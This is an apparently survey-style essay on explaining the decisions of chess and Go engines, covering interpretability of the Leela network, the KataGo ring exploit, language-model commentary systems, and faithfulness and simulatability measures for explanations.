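Lin, Jin and colleagues have gone furthest in following a single decision through a chess network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They studied BT4, a newer Leela network, and approximated its layers with thousands of "features", each responding to a pattern such as an enemy knight on a square. Only 30 features in each part of a layer are active on any one square, few enough to inspect and switch off.

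In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 supports the queen, and Black's rook on f7 doesn't guard h7. BT4 solves 99.6 percent of one-move checkmates, but here it gave a slightly higher probability, 35.8 percent, to a pawn capture. The table shows how their changes affected the probability of the checkmating move.

| Change | Probability of checkmating move |
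|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the bishop's information from reaching h7 in three features | 23.4% |
| Push strongly against those three features | 0.7% |
| Copy the "guarded by enemy rook" signal onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Switch off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove that pawn from the board | 91.7% |

The first three changes support an explanation a beginner could follow: the queen can take on h7 because the bishop protects it and Black's rook doesn't cover the square. Each reason predicts what happens when someone alters the matching signal.

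It is harder to explain why the network preferred the wrong move. White's pawn on g2 plays no part in the checkmate, yet switching off the pawn's feature more than triples the checkmate's probability. Lin and colleagues conclude that the pawn makes the network treat its queen and king as secure, which biases it towards caution, an effect they call "defensive fixation". The pawn feature clearly affects the checkmate's probability, but there is weaker evidence that it does so through these steps. Suppressing the feature they associate with a protected queen raised the probability by less than four percentage points, compared with 62 for the pawn feature. Saying that the network "felt too safe to attack" would describe a partly tested chain of causes as a state of mind.

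They also compared BT4's two most likely moves across many positions. The 100 most influential features for one move overlapped with those for the other by only about 7 percent on average. Largely separate features support the two moves, and the network compares the moves only by their final scores. People often ask why an engine preferred one move to another, and they expect an answer that weighs both on the same scale, such as king safety.

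### The encircled group

In Go, a group of stones is alive if the opponent can't capture it. Strong players constantly judge which groups are alive, and KataGo often makes moves that save its own groups or kill its opponent's. The natural explanation is that KataGo understands which groups are alive, and this explanation fits nearly every game it plays.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat the Go engine KataGo, with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't rescue the ring while it still can, and loses the whole group. The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo playing without search, 95.7 percent when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, and still 72 percent when it used ten million. The adversary loses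 to human amateurs, but human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

The ring plays the same role as moving the key in the maze example. In ordinary games, a program that correctly judges whether groups are alive will make much the same moves as one whose method fails on rings. Rings arise through legal play, and a person who understood why groups live would not need to have seen many of them. This counts against defending the natural explanation on the grounds that rings are rare in KataGo's training and that failing on them is like blundering on an unfamiliar map. The win rates don't show which internal calculation fails, so they can't provide a causal explanation to replace the natural one.

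The weakness has also proved hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the ring. The limited benefit of the extra training suggests that KataGo's weakness was not just due to a few missing examples.

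A short explanation for beginners can still be more accurate: "It is very good at judging which groups are alive, except when the stones form a ring." The exception is easy to learn and changes what the listener predicts. An explainer working from ordinary games would have no reason to include it.

### What can be put into words

The lines an engine searches translate most directly into plain language. "If the rook takes, Black gives checkmate" describes a branch of the tree, and anyone with access to the search can check that the engine examined it and that the move depended on it. Stockfish 8's handwritten terms translate nearly as directly, but an explainer of a current engine can't rely on them. Some calculations inside networks also have tested plain-language descriptions, such as the bishop's support for h7 or a rook's future checkmate. These tests cover particular positions in particular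 networks, so an explainer would need to repeat them for a new move.

Other concepts, including king safety in AlphaZero and most of the Go vocabulary, match patterns in the activations but have not been shown to affect the choice of a given move. An explainer can say that these concepts are true of the position, but the probes don't support saying that the engine chose a move because of them.

Much of the process has no known counterpart in human concepts. Lin and colleagues could not interpret some of BT4's features, and their approximation leaves out part of what each layer computes. Language models also struggled to label the features reliably. Some of what has no name may still be teachable. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used puzzles to teach AlphaZero's unnamed concepts to four grandmasters. An average over thousands of search lines is hard to explain for a different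 reason. Each line can be put into words, but no listener could take in all of them. Any short explanation must therefore select a few lines, and it is faithful only if changing those lines would have changed the move.

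## Commentary written from moves and engine scores

Most programs that write game commentary use very little of an engine's search. They receive the board, the move and perhaps a score or a suggested move, which a language model turns into prose. Because that prose may be false, for example by mentioning a bishop that was captured earlier, researchers have concentrated on keeping comments grounded, or true of the position. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Game Commentary*, surveyed 45 datasets and methods and named factual accuracy among the main demands on such systems.

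### Learning from forum players

Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, collected about 298,000 pairs of moves and comments from GameKnot, a site where members annotate their own games. Their network learned to write comments like the members' from three kinds of facts: which piece moved and where, which attacks involved that piece, and Stockfish's score before and after the move.

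About 31 percent of the forum comments gave a plan or a rationale, such as "Trying to force a way to eliminate d5". Jhamtani and colleagues left these comments out because they varied too much for a model to learn. Their program described moves, judged them and compared them with alternatives, but it wasn't designed to explain why players chose them.

Even if it had tried, the reasons in its training data were people's. GameKnot members had played the moves, and Stockfish only scored them. A program trained on such comments learns how players talk about their own moves, which is close to the case Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

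Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, did attempt the planning comments. They trained a neural chess engine together with a text model, which could use the engine's internal summary of the board, its estimate of the chance of winning, and a line of moves the engine predicted by playing against itself. Raters who could play chess scored the comments out of five. Replacing a weak engine with a stronger one slightly raised the average scores for accuracy, from 3.62 to 3.74, and insight, from 3.32 to 3.49. Training rewarded text that resembled forum comments, whether or not it reported the predicted line correctly.

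In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022), Lee, Wu and colleagues gave the engine direct control over part of each comment. They trained small models to label forum comments, with labels such as "good", "blunder" or the alternative move that the comment suggested. The commentary model then learned to write a comment from the position, the move and the labels. For a new position, the engine, Leela, supplied the labels. It compared the chance of winning after its own best move with the chance after the move played, and the size of the gap determined whether the label was "good", "mistake" or something else.

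In these comments, the language model adds its own reasons to Leela's verdicts. One comment reads "Best is 25...b5 with pressure on white's a pawn." Leela chose the pawn move to b5, and the language model added the claim about pressure on the a-pawn. In another, the program correctly marked Black's move as good but gave a false reason, that White's rooks couldn't move.

Lee and colleagues had crowdworkers solve chess puzzles, then asked them which comments they preferred. The workers preferred the new program's comments to those from Jhamtani and colleagues' program in 72 to 75 percent of cases. A comparison with a version that saw the same board but got no labels is more informative. For the two kinds of comment that depend most on Leela, judging a move and comparing it with another, the workers preferred the labelled version only 55 and 54 percent of the time, which is hard to distinguish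 from chance with 100 cases in each comparison. Some workers also marked down accurate comments because they disagreed with Leela.

### Concepts read from Leela

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, tried to supply the missing reasons by reading concepts from Leela's network, much as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. They used 21 of Stockfish 8's handwritten terms, such as White's king safety. For each term, they scored 200,000 positions with Stockfish and kept the top and bottom 5 percent. They then took Leela's activations for these positions from the last layer before the network outputs its moves and value, and fitted a flat boundary between the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary. Moving a position's activations along the vector for White's king safety makes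 them more like those of positions with a safe white king, by this measure.

To comment on a move, the system measures how far the position shifts in each concept's direction:

change in concept = (concept vector · activations after the move) − (concept vector · activations before the move)

The concepts that change most go into a prompt for OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, together with the engine's evaluation and a list of every attack on the board. In one example, Black moves the queen to d3, and the selected concepts include Black's passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). GPT-4o wrote that the queen supports the passed pawn on c3. Without the concepts, it had falsely claimed that the queen was avoiding exchanges.

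Five players, with an average Chess.com rating of 1776, rated comments on 50 moves. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Words per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameKnot members | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
| Program of Jhamtani and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 26.2 |
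| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 28.5 |

The concepts helped more than the engine's evaluation did, mainly by preventing crude errors. GPT-4o alone mentioned illegal moves or missing pieces in 46 percent of its comments, and the full system did so in 20 percent. Mistakes about long-term advantage, which a beginner is least able to catch, stayed at 28 percent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that none of their raters were novices.

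Kim and colleagues' method doesn't establish that these comments give Leela's own reasons, although the concept vectors come from Leela and they describe the concepts as ones that the engine "focuses on". The method measures the change in a concept by comparing two boards, and the result would be the same whether Leela favoured the move or would never have played it. The moves came from GameKnot games, so in many cases Leela may well have preferred another. As with the AlphaZero probes, it is also unclear whether the network uses these concepts at all.

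### A Go player that writes before it moves

Go has much less written commentary than chess for a language model to learn from. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes up for this with text generated from KataGo's output. The researchers took more than ten million positions from games between strong players and used KataGo to list up to ten candidate moves for each, with the likely continuations and chances of winning. A template turned each list into a short analysis that states whose turn it is, goes through several moves and their continuations, and names the best move. The researchers then trained a language model called LoGos on a mixture of these analyses, 100,000 human comments, and long worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

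They then improved LoGos by reinforcement learning. LoGos wrote an analysis and chose a move, and the reward depended on where KataGo ranked that move. KataGo's first choice earned up to 1, its second or third up to 0.8, and its fourth to tenth up to 0.6, with small deductions for misjudging the chance of winning. The reward did not depend on whether the analysis was correct, so a good move with a nonsensical reason could earn the full reward.

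On 1,000 test positions, the larger version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 87.8 percent for a version of KataGo that imitates top amateurs and professionals. Ma and colleagues also asked several top amateur players to check 226 of LoGos's answers. The move was right in 218 of them, but only 121 of the explanations for those moves were correct, while 60 were ambiguous and 37 were wrong. LoGos sometimes misused Go's technical terms, of which there are more than 600. It also produced phrases such as "establishing strong positional influence", which suit almost any opening move and would help a beginner very little.

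LoGos explains its own move, not KataGo's. It writes the analysis before naming the move, so the analysis could be part of how it decides, and learning to write the analysis seems to matter. When Ma and colleagues trained a smaller version to name moves without the template's analysis, its accuracy stayed below 50 percent, compared with 88 percent for the same-sized model trained with it. This doesn't show that the reasons in a particular answer produced the move. The 37 correct moves with wrong explanations are a reason to doubt that they did, though a false belief can also lead to a good move. Ma and colleagues did not test this by altering a sentence of the analysis and checking whether LoGos still chose the same move.

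### Word overlap and model judges

For years, researchers graded commentary mainly by word overlap, usually with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a text shares with a human-written one. "The knight attacks the queen" and "the knight attacks the rook" overlap heavily, even if only one is true. "White's queen must move now" could make the same point as the first sentence, but the two share only the word "queen".

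Jhamtani and colleagues' own results show how misleading BLEU scores can be. One baseline inserted the names of pieces and squares into fixed sentences. People judged its comments correct for 91.5 percent of moves, compared with 64.8 percent for the neural network and 70.4 percent for GameKnot members. Yet its BLEU score on move descriptions was the lowest of any system the researchers tried, at 0.72 out of 100, while the network scored 1.85.

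They also asked whether people could infer the move from the comment. The fixed sentences did best again, at 92.9 percent, but they usually named the move. Recoverability is a harder test because it blanks out the choice first.

Kim and colleagues built a judge from a language model, which can assess meaning as well as wording, and gave it an engine's evaluation. Its scores for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency correlated moderately with those of the five players (0.40 to 0.56), whereas word overlap mostly correlated negatively with the players' ratings. But the judge does not score correctness. It rated GPT-4o's unaided comments 0.79 for relevance and the GameKnot members' comments 0.51, although the players had found the two about equally relevant and GPT-4o's the least correct of all. Kim and colleagues suggest using the judge to train future commentators, which would reward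 them for sounding relevant without directly penalising them for being wrong.

### Checking one claim at a time

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAMECOMMBENCH*, look for errors more systematically. Their benchmark covers chess, Go, football, basketball and the video game League of Legends, and scores description, analysis and background information separately. In the board games, the commentator sees the position, the move and the few moves before it, but no engine output. The moves again come from games between people.

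To score the analysis, a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, splits it into single claims and marks the logical links between them, such as cause or contrast. It then judges each claim and each link. A link counts only if the claims at both ends are supported and the relation between them holds. The score, which Zheng and colleagues call analytical faithfulness, is

(supported claims + valid links) / (all claims + all links)

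In the invented rook position from the discussion of Stockfish, suppose White has pushed a pawn to h3 and a commentator writes, "This gives White's king an escape square, so Black's rook can't give checkmate on e1, so White will win the a-pawn." The first two claims are true, and the first causes the second. The third is false because Black can defend the pawn, so the link from the second claim to the third also fails. Two of the three claims and one of the two links are correct, which gives a score of 3/5, or 0.6.

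The six models Zheng and colleagues tested averaged 0.246 across the five games, while human commentary scored 0.78. The three open models, whose weights anyone can download, scored between 0.124 and 0.190. The table gives the scores for the other three. Its last two columns combine chess and Go and are based on a random quarter of the board-game moves.

| Model | All five games, minimal thinking | Board games, minimal thinking | Board games, maximum thinking |
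|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.439 | 0.250 | 0.364 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.300 | 0.235 | 0.246 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.258 | 0.206 | 0.532 |

All three did worse on chess and Go than on the whole set. Reasoning at length before writing made a large difference to Gemini's results and almost none to Claude's. The low average describes these six models when they reasoned least, and stronger models have appeared since, so it shouldn't be taken as a limit on what AI commentary can do.

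The gap between models and people is also less certain than it looks. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 81 percent of its decisions about links, and no chess or Go engine checked the claims. The judge is told to rely mainly on a list of events that another model extracted from the human commentary and the board. If a model pointed out a real threat that the human commentator had ignored, the judge might reject it as unsupported. The human comments may benefit because the list is partly drawn from them.

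This measure does not penalize omissions. A comment with one true claim scores 1, and human commentators scored much higher than GPT-5.4 with slightly shorter chains of reasoning. To offset this, Zheng and colleagues report the length of the longest valid chain as a separate score. The same pattern appears in Kim and colleagues' ratings, where the most correct comments averaged nine words and were the least complete. One consists only of the claim that Black moves his queen to a safe square. Simplifying a comment for a beginner therefore tends to make it better grounded, but may remove the reason for the move.

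### True of the board, irrelevant to the choice

Zheng and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean truth about the game, or grounding. A comment can get a perfect score and still misrepresent why an engine moved. In the rook position, the engine pushed its pawn to h3 because taking the pawn on a7 would have allowed checkmate on e1. Suppose the commentator writes, "The pawn on h3 guards g4, so Black's rook can't safely settle there." Both claims are true and the first explains the second, so the comment scores 1. But none of the lines the engine compared had a rook on g4.

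If White's king is moved to f1, it guards e1, so the checkmate is no longer possible and the engine takes the pawn on a7. But a pawn on h3 would still guard g4, so a beginner who believed the comment would expect the engine to push the pawn to h3 again.

None of these studies, from 2018 to 2026, runs this kind of test. They check whether a comment fits the move, whether people prefer it, or whether its claims are correct. In most of them, people chose the moves, so there was no engine decision to explain. The verdict in Lee and colleagues' comments comes closest to a faithful statement. It is designed to repeat Leela's evaluation, and does so as long as the language model follows its label. Cui and colleagues test whether a description lets someone play the engine's strategy. Two other systems, LLAMIA and QUEEN, connect the explainer to the engine's internal state.

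Kim and colleagues have most of what they would need to test directly whether a comment gives Leela's reason for a move. They could generate a comment on a move Leela chose, then remove the concept the comment mentions from Leela's activations. If the comment attributes the move to king safety and Leela still chooses it without that concept, king safety was probably not the reason, even if the white king is safer.

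## Whether a listener can recover the strategy from the words

Removing a concept from an engine's activations requires access to the engine and a safe way to edit it. A simpler test needs only a listener. If an explanation conveys how an engine chooses its moves, someone who reads it should be better at working out those moves than someone who sees only the board.

### Two ways to score a listener

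To measure recoverability, a tester blanks out the move in an explanation, shows the listener the board and the remaining text, and asks which move the text explains:

recoverability = moves correctly inferred / explanations shown

To measure simulatability gain, the tester asks the listener to predict what the agent will do in new situations, with and without the explanation:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

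A listener who already predicts well has little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the room that is left:

normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

Suppose a beginner predicts an engine's moves in 20 new positions and gets 8 right unaided and 11 right after reading an explanation. The gain is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. The normalised gain, which divides this by the unaided error rate, is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, so the explanation removed a quarter of the beginner's errors. A club player who goes from 16 to 18 has a smaller gain, 0.10, but a larger normalised gain, 0.50.

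Suppose the beginner reads 20 explanations with the moves blanked out and names 9 of the moves, a recoverability of 0.45. If the beginner can name 8 of the moves from the board alone, the explanations added only one correct answer.

Mayne and colleagues applied their measure to 18 language models that explained their own answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted those models' answers for similar patients. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 percent. Although the explanations helped on average, 5 to 15 percent of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

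Earlier researchers had people make the predictions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation this way and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. Another problem is that written explanations often reveal the answer they explain. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human-written explanations did so about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another.

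Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, avoided this by asking about different inputs, a test called counterfactual simulatability. In their example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people there don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect GPT-4 to think pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't. They scored explanations on two things:

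precision = questions where the listener's expectation matched the model's answer / questions where the explanation gave the listener an expectation

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

An explanation that covers only pork in Casablanca could be precise but not general. On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations.

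### Playing from a description

Cui and colleagues used a related test in chess that scored how well a listener plays from a description, rather than how many moves match. They took 100 puzzles from Lichess and extracted part of Stockfish's strategy for each one. They kept only Stockfish's best move at the solver's turns and the three best replies at the opponent's turns. So a puzzle in which the solver moves twice and the opponent once has a tree of seven moves: the first move, three replies, and an answer to each.

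The testers gave each tree to a language model, either o3 or the open model gpt-oss-120b, and asked for a short description that another player could follow. Another copy of one of these models, the listener, then played the puzzle from the description. After each of the listener's moves, the testers tried three replies by the opponent, recorded how the listener answered each, and continued with the reply it had handled worst. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning from the final position.

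Trying several replies matters because a bad strategy can look good against one opponent. Cui and colleagues give the example of always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, which does as well as any other strategy against a random opponent but loses to anyone who plays paper. The table shows the average scores obtained with descriptions written by o3.

| What the listener received besides the board | o3 as listener | gpt-oss-120b as listener |
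|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of relevant concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| Description that o3 had criticised and revised | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| Raw tree | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish playing, for comparison | 0.877 | 0.877 |

With o3 as the listener, the first description closed three quarters of the gap to Stockfish and the raw tree closed 90 percent. That difference is small, given that scores for the same description varied by about 0.04 from run to run. The revised description did as well as the tree. So the descriptions preserved most of the information o3 needed from these small trees.

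Concept names, such as "fork", did not help o3, and they helped the weaker listener much less than a description did. This is a problem for commentary built around concepts, like that of Kim and colleagues, because a concept can be relevant to a position without identifying a move. When o3 had to write a description from the concept names alone, it added moves of its own. In one puzzle it recommended capturing with the queen, when Black's only legal capture was with the king.

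The scores also depend on the listener's own skill. In Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, o3 scored 0.083 unaided, 0.388 with a description and 0.453 with the raw tree, while the engine scored 0.651. The tree contained the moves o3 needed, so copying them should have brought it close to the engine's score. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3 used the tree as a hint and relied partly on its own judgement.

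The version of o3 they used dates from April 2025, and language models have since become better at chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. A stronger listener would probably score higher without help, which would leave less room for a description to improve its score.

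### Thirty students

Cui and colleagues also tested their descriptions on the 30 university students. They took 30 puzzles from *Chess Tactics for Kids*, a 2003 book, and used its solutions as human-written descriptions. Each student solved ten puzzles unaided, ten with the book's text and ten with text by o3. The researchers rotated the puzzles so that each appeared in all three conditions.

The students gave a move for every position in the tree where it was their turn. This let the researchers score the same answers twice, once against only the opponent's best replies (the main line) and once against three replies at each turn. A perfect score was 0.722.

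| Players | Main line: no text | Main line: book | Main line: o3 | Three replies: no text | Three replies: book | Three replies: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| Rated up to 800 | 0.415 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 |
| Rated 801–1300 | 0.459 | 0.584 | 0.641 | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.550 |
| Rated 1301–2000 | 0.569 | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.581 |

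Both kinds of text helped. On average, the students did slightly better with o3's text on the main line and slightly better with the book's text when the opponent could deviate. The weakest players showed the same pattern. The strongest players did at least as well with the book's text as with o3's in both tests.

However, the comparison between the two texts is weak evidence. Each average for all 30 students has a reported spread of 0.12 to 0.13. If that is the variation between students, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two averages by about 0.03. The book and o3 differ by 0.031 on the main line and 0.018 with three replies, so either difference could easily be chance. The benefit of having some text is more certain because it is larger, at 0.08 to 0.15. Differences within a rating band are even less certain than those between the two texts, because each band contains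 only some of the 25 students who reported a rating.

The change between the two tests is more informative because it compares the same students' answers to the same puzzles. Allowing three replies lowered the average by 0.091 with o3's text and 0.042 with the book's. This fits the researchers' view that o3's text conveys the main line well but prepares people less well for deviations. However, they don't report how much the drop varied between students.

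This is surprising, because o3's descriptions cover the deviations explicitly. For one puzzle, the book explains in a single sentence that White can give up the queen and win it back with a knight fork. o3's description lists three replies by Black with an answer to each, and wrongly calls a black knight a pawn. Perhaps a beginner who understands the fork can find it again after an unexpected reply, while a list of moves is harder to use and one error in it can cause confusion. The study didn't test this.

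When o3 solved the same puzzles, it did better with its own text than with the book in both tests, and its main-line score was perfect. The students did slightly better with the book against opponents who deviate, so an experimenter who tested o3 instead of students would have preferred o3's text for that case too.

### Guessing a hidden move

In Cui and colleagues' puzzles, Stockfish chose the moves and a language model described them. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) studied language models that explain their own moves. In the main test, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose a move in each of 200 endgame puzzles and explained it in three styles: brief, step by step, and as a teacher. Parfenova removed the moves from the explanations and asked three models to infer each move from the board and the remaining text.

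GPT-4.1-mini itself inferred 38 to 40 percent of the moves, depending on the style. Llama-3.3-70B inferred 7 to 8 percent and Qwen3-32B 6 to 10 percent. Longer, step-by-step explanations did not help GPT-4.1-mini.

The highest figure is the hardest to interpret because GPT-4.1-mini had chosen the moves itself and might choose the same ones again regardless of the explanations. To rule this out, one would have to show it the boards without the explanations. Parfenova ran that control only with Llama and Qwen, on 50 of the puzzles. The table gives the share of moves they inferred.

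| What the listener saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| Explanation only, moves removed | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Board and explanation, moves removed | 0.073 | 0.020 |
| Board and an explanation of a different puzzle | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Board and explanation, moves left in | 0.680 | 0.737 |

With about 150 attempts in each condition, Llama got roughly four more moves right than it did with the board alone, and Qwen got two more. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The last row shows that the models could do the task when the text named the move.

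In these control tests, more than half of the models' answers to the masked explanations contained no readable move, and Parfenova counted these as failures. This lowers the scores but can't be the main reason they are low, because in the full set of 200 puzzles, nearly all of Llama's answers were readable and it still inferred fewer than one move in ten.

Deciding what to remove from an explanation is hard. In the rook position discussed earlier, "It gives the king an escape square on h2" nearly reveals that White moved the h-pawn, but the square is also part of the reason for the move. Parfenova checked 60 explanations after removing the moves and found that 57 percent still contained hints, such as mentions of promoting a pawn. A stricter version removed all such hints, along with squares and phrases that a genuine reason might need, but this made little difference for Llama or Qwen.

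An explanation of a different puzzle is a useful control, but it can distract the listener. In another experiment, Parfenova had a model rank all legal moves by probability. In the tests with brief explanations, the model ranked the solution in its top three for 42 percent of puzzles when it was given only the board, and for 26 percent when it was also given an unrelated explanation. A real explanation can therefore beat an unrelated one just by being less distracting, so testers also need the board-only condition.

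GPT-4.1-mini played chess poorly, finding the solution in fewer than one puzzle in ten and making illegal moves about half the time. Its explanations could still be faithful, and they did fit the chosen move better than the solution, which GPT-4.1-mini inferred only 6 to 9 percent of the time. But the results may not apply to models that play well.

Familiar concepts made the moves easier to infer. GPT-4.1-mini inferred 55 percent of the moves from its explanations of pawn endings when they mentioned an idea typical of such endings, compared with 26 percent when they didn't. But the moves were hardly more likely to be correct (14 percent compared with 11 percent). A beginner might find explanations with familiar terms more convincing and easier to follow to a wrong move.

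### Predicting the move for the wrong reasons

A high score can come from the text giving the answer away. Hase and colleagues corrected for this by testing whether a listener could name the model's answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. They calculated the gain separately for explanations that gave the answer away and those that didn't, then averaged the two:

leakage-adjusted gain = (gain when the text gives the answer away + gain when it doesn't) / 2

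This stops the more common kind from dominating the result. They don't regard revealing the answer as a fault in itself, since good explanations usually reveal it.

Asking about new situations reduces this problem, but the listener may then ignore the explanation and solve the task on its own. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models act as listeners and predict how a program would sort texts into categories. The program was wrong in half of the test cases, so a listener who always chose the correct category would score 0.5. On several datasets, listeners scored above 0.7 when they knew only the task and the category names. They anticipated many of the program's mistakes without an explanation, and adding one usually changed little.

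Replacing the category names with neutral labels made the task harder to solve directly but allowed a different shortcut. An explanation that only matched each name to its label beat every genuine explanation of the program's internal concepts. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of uninformative explanation as a control, using several listeners, and testing more cases where the program makes mistakes.

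The last recommendation is especially relevant to chess because Stockfish nearly always plays a good move, so a listener who solves the puzzle will usually choose the same one. When an engine blunders, as in the position where it brought its queen to h5, a good player would choose a different move, and only information about the engine would help them predict what it played.

Good advice can also improve a listener's score without describing the engine's reasons. *Chess Tactics for Kids* was written to teach children, not to explain Stockfish, yet its text made the students play more like Stockfish. Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it preserves the strategy well enough for a player to choose the intended moves. The book's solutions can be faithful by that definition, but they provide no evidence about how Stockfish found those moves.

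Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, look for ideas of this kind. They give a language model four positions that arise after Stockfish's best move and four that arise after a weaker one. The model then writes a yes-or-no rule that separates the two groups, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". The researchers test the rule on new positions of both kinds, and on a third group where the game began with the best move but a later mistake lost the advantage. The rule's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

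Rules that models wrote directly scored between 0.03 and 0.17 on average. Many only described the boards the model had seen. One rule from Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, which was also true after the later mistake.

Press and Golubev got better results by collecting general rules that hold more often in winning positions than in losing ones, then choosing those that fit the position. This raised the averages to between 0.17 and 0.30, and sets of rules with higher scores agreed with Stockfish's preferences more often. Press and Golubev don't examine how Stockfish reaches its evaluation, and they say the score doesn't measure whether the ideas match the engine's reasoning.

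### Faithful explanations that a listener can't use

A faithful explanation can also fail these tests. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a printout of all the numbers that define a model. The printout is perfectly faithful, but no person could use it to predict anything.

Engine trees become unreadable in the same way. In one of Cui and colleagues' puzzles, keeping five replies instead of one expanded the tree from 3 moves to 11. The description only doubled in length, because o3 wrote more concisely. In longer puzzles, models sometimes left out whole branches, which makes the text easier to read but leaves the listener unprepared for some replies.

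A short explanation can be faithful and still fail to identify a move because it fits several. "It went for the pawn on f7, which nothing protects" was faithful to the invented engine that moved its queen to h5, because a programming error made that engine overlook the black king's protection of the pawn. But White had three moves that attack f7, two with the queen and one with the bishop, so a listener who didn't know the move would often guess wrong. The same explanation would do better in a test of simulatability gain, because it correctly implies that the engine would have left its queen where it was if a black knight had also guarded f7.

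A low gain may be due more to the listener or the agent than to the explanation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained language models to explain their behaviour and tested the explanations on five other models. The explanations helped the weaker listeners but misled the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a case where training made a model's behaviour easier to predict even without an explanation, so the explanation could add less.

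The result also depends on which situations the tester chooses. On ordinary Go games, the explanation "KataGo understands which groups are alive" would probably produce a positive gain, and only a tester who included positions with rings of stones would find the mistake.

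## Explainers connected to the engine's internal state

Most commentary programs receive only an engine's printed output. Two systems from autumn 2026, LLAMIA and QUEEN, give a language model access to Leela's activations. These activations could contain privileged information, meaning facts about the engine that can't be learned from the board alone. An explainer with that information might identify which of several plausible reasons led to a move.

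### Thirty-two extra tokens

In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) built LLAMIA from an open language model, Qwen3-14B, and BT4, the Leela network that Lin and colleagues traced. A language model converts each token of text (a word or part of a word) to a list of numbers. LLAMIA takes BT4's activations from the second-to-last of its 15 layers, and a small converter network turns them into 32 such lists. The language model then processes these alongside its ordinary text, as if they were 32 extra tokens.

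The researchers left Leela unchanged throughout training. They first trained the converter alone, on about five million positions, until the language model could name Leela's preferred move from the 32 tokens. They then trained the converter and the language model together by reinforcement learning. The tasks included commenting on games, predicting which move a human would play, and predicting how interesting Lichess users would find a puzzle.

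A second version, trained for comparison, received Leela's output only as text listing its top moves with their probabilities and values. LLAMIA received this text as well as the tokens. The table also includes three other versions. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and actual interest, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What the language model received | Commentary score (0 to 1) | Human moves predicted | Puzzle interest |
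|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from an engine | 0.13 | 34% | 0.07 |
| 32 tokens from a network that encodes the board but doesn't play | 0.29 | 39% | 0.08 |
| Leela's output as text | 0.40 | 45% | 0.08 |
| 32 tokens from Leela | 0.73 | 53% | 0.52 |
| Both text and tokens from Leela (LLAMIA) | 0.75 | 53% | 0.52 |

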